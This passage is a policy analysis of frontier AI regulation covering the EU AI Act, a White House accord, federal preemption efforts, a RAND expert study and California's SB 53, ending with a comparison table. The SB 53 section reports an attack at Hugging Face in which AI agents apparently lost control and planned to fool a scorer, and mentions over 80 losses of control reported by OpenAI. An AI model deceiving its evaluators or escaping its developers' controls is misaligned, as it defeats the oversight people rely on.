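The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data and have a copyright policy. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that models with systemic risk carry further duties on cybersecurity and reporting. Their developers must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers should always examine, and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused to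 sign.

Under the Act, these duties apply from August 2, 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no official can do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

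The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but still doesn't specify how much may remain, and the code lets each company set its own criteria for an acceptable level. Adrian Kent found the same gap in physicists' risk assessments of the Brookhaven collider.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord's name therefore need not refer to machines far more capable than people.

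On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord does well on the first test of enforceability because it names six companies and needs no threshold. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is less clear what the auditor must look for, because the standards come a month after the hiring deadline. The commitments are voluntary, and the announcement set no penalty for missing a deadline.

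A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. If one of the six announced an independent audit that never took place, a state could sue it for deceiving the public, much as California has sued OpenAI over its assurances about testing. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This only works if the promise is public. In August the White House shared the outline of a separate voluntary security framework with a handful of companies, LaCasse reports, but did not publish its details. More than two dozen advocates asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

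Pledges can also become statutes. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. The legislature then made publishing a framework compulsory. Outside audits could also go from voluntary to compulsory, as they already have in Illinois.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into its 2025 budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump later signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, the agencies have to persuade a court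 that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

Since then, proposals to override state laws have offered the states something in return. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would do this for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes duties on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers much like the states' own, and a role for independent verification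 organizations. The same sponsors' Frontier Act and the bipartisan Senate draft would also override state laws.

Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office on January 3 lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The complaint about a patchwork of laws is weaker for catastrophic risk than for other AI issues, because the state laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both California's deadline and New York's. Both laws also allow regulators to accept a federal reporting system that is at least as strict. The greater danger is that a federal override would freeze the rules. If Congress copied SB 53's definition of an incident and barred the states from changing it, only Congress could lower the threshold after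 the next near miss.

### What 24 experts expected to work

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy which measures would make a catastrophe less likely. The experts judged 11 kinds of measures over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again.

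The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and grew more skeptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI the least. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

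The experts' favorite measures are among the hardest to enforce. They considered how feasible each measure was as well as how desirable, so a strict rule could rank low because they expected it to fail in a legislature, even if they thought it would prevent accidents. They answered in January and February 2025. Illinois has since enacted mandatory audits, so they were probably too pessimistic about what a state could pass, but so far they have been right about Congress. The panel had only 24 participants, and a different one might have ranked the measures differently.

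### Whether disclosure deals with the catastrophe

The main criticism of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they define a catastrophe but do not forbid releasing a model that might cause one. A company that believes its next model has a 5% chance of killing thousands of people may release it if it publishes an honest summary of its assessment and follows its own framework. It can also make the framework vague enough that it is hard to break.

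The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of SB 53, and the result supports the law's critics. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A cyberattack by a model counts only if the damage amounts to a catastrophe. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the agents' plan to fool the scorer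 fits that description, though Snow evidently didn't think it did.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have been more likely to catch it. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Examples included a model acting on its own or a technical control failing. Newsom's veto and the later compromise therefore left California without the kind of report it turned out to need.

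The public won't see any reports that companies file. They are exempt from public records requests, though state officials may share them with legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). The first public summary, which will combine incidents and leave out names, is due in 2027.

Defenders, including Bommasani and colleagues, reply that disclosure produces the evidence on which stricter laws depend. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Congress followed a similar sequence in chemical safety. It first made plants report what they stored and released, and four years later told regulators to require accident prevention plans. The reports may have helped bring about the later requirement, but the sequence doesn't prove it.

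The reply is convincing for published frameworks, which let outsiders compare companies and give a court something to hold them to. It is much less convincing for incident reports as the two states have defined them. Apart from some cases of deception, a company has to report only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, but regulators most need a record of near misses. American pilots have long been able to report close calls to a system run by NASA. A lower threshold for AI companies would probably produce many such reports, given the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general. New York's new office may be able to ask for them under its own rules, without a new law.

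The table applies the five tests to the main texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Who must act | Threshold | Duties an outsider can check | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers, cloud companies | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Audits, shutdown ability, 72-hour reports; "unreasonable" risk is hard to check | California attorney general | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
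| SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for most duties | Published framework, 15-day reports | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers | Same as SB 53 | Published framework, 72-hour reports, registration | New York attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
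| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Developers | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, testing, incident reports; acceptable risk is undefined | European Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six named companies | None needed | Safety team and auditor by December 31, 2026 | None | None stated | Voluntary; standards due January 31, 2027 |
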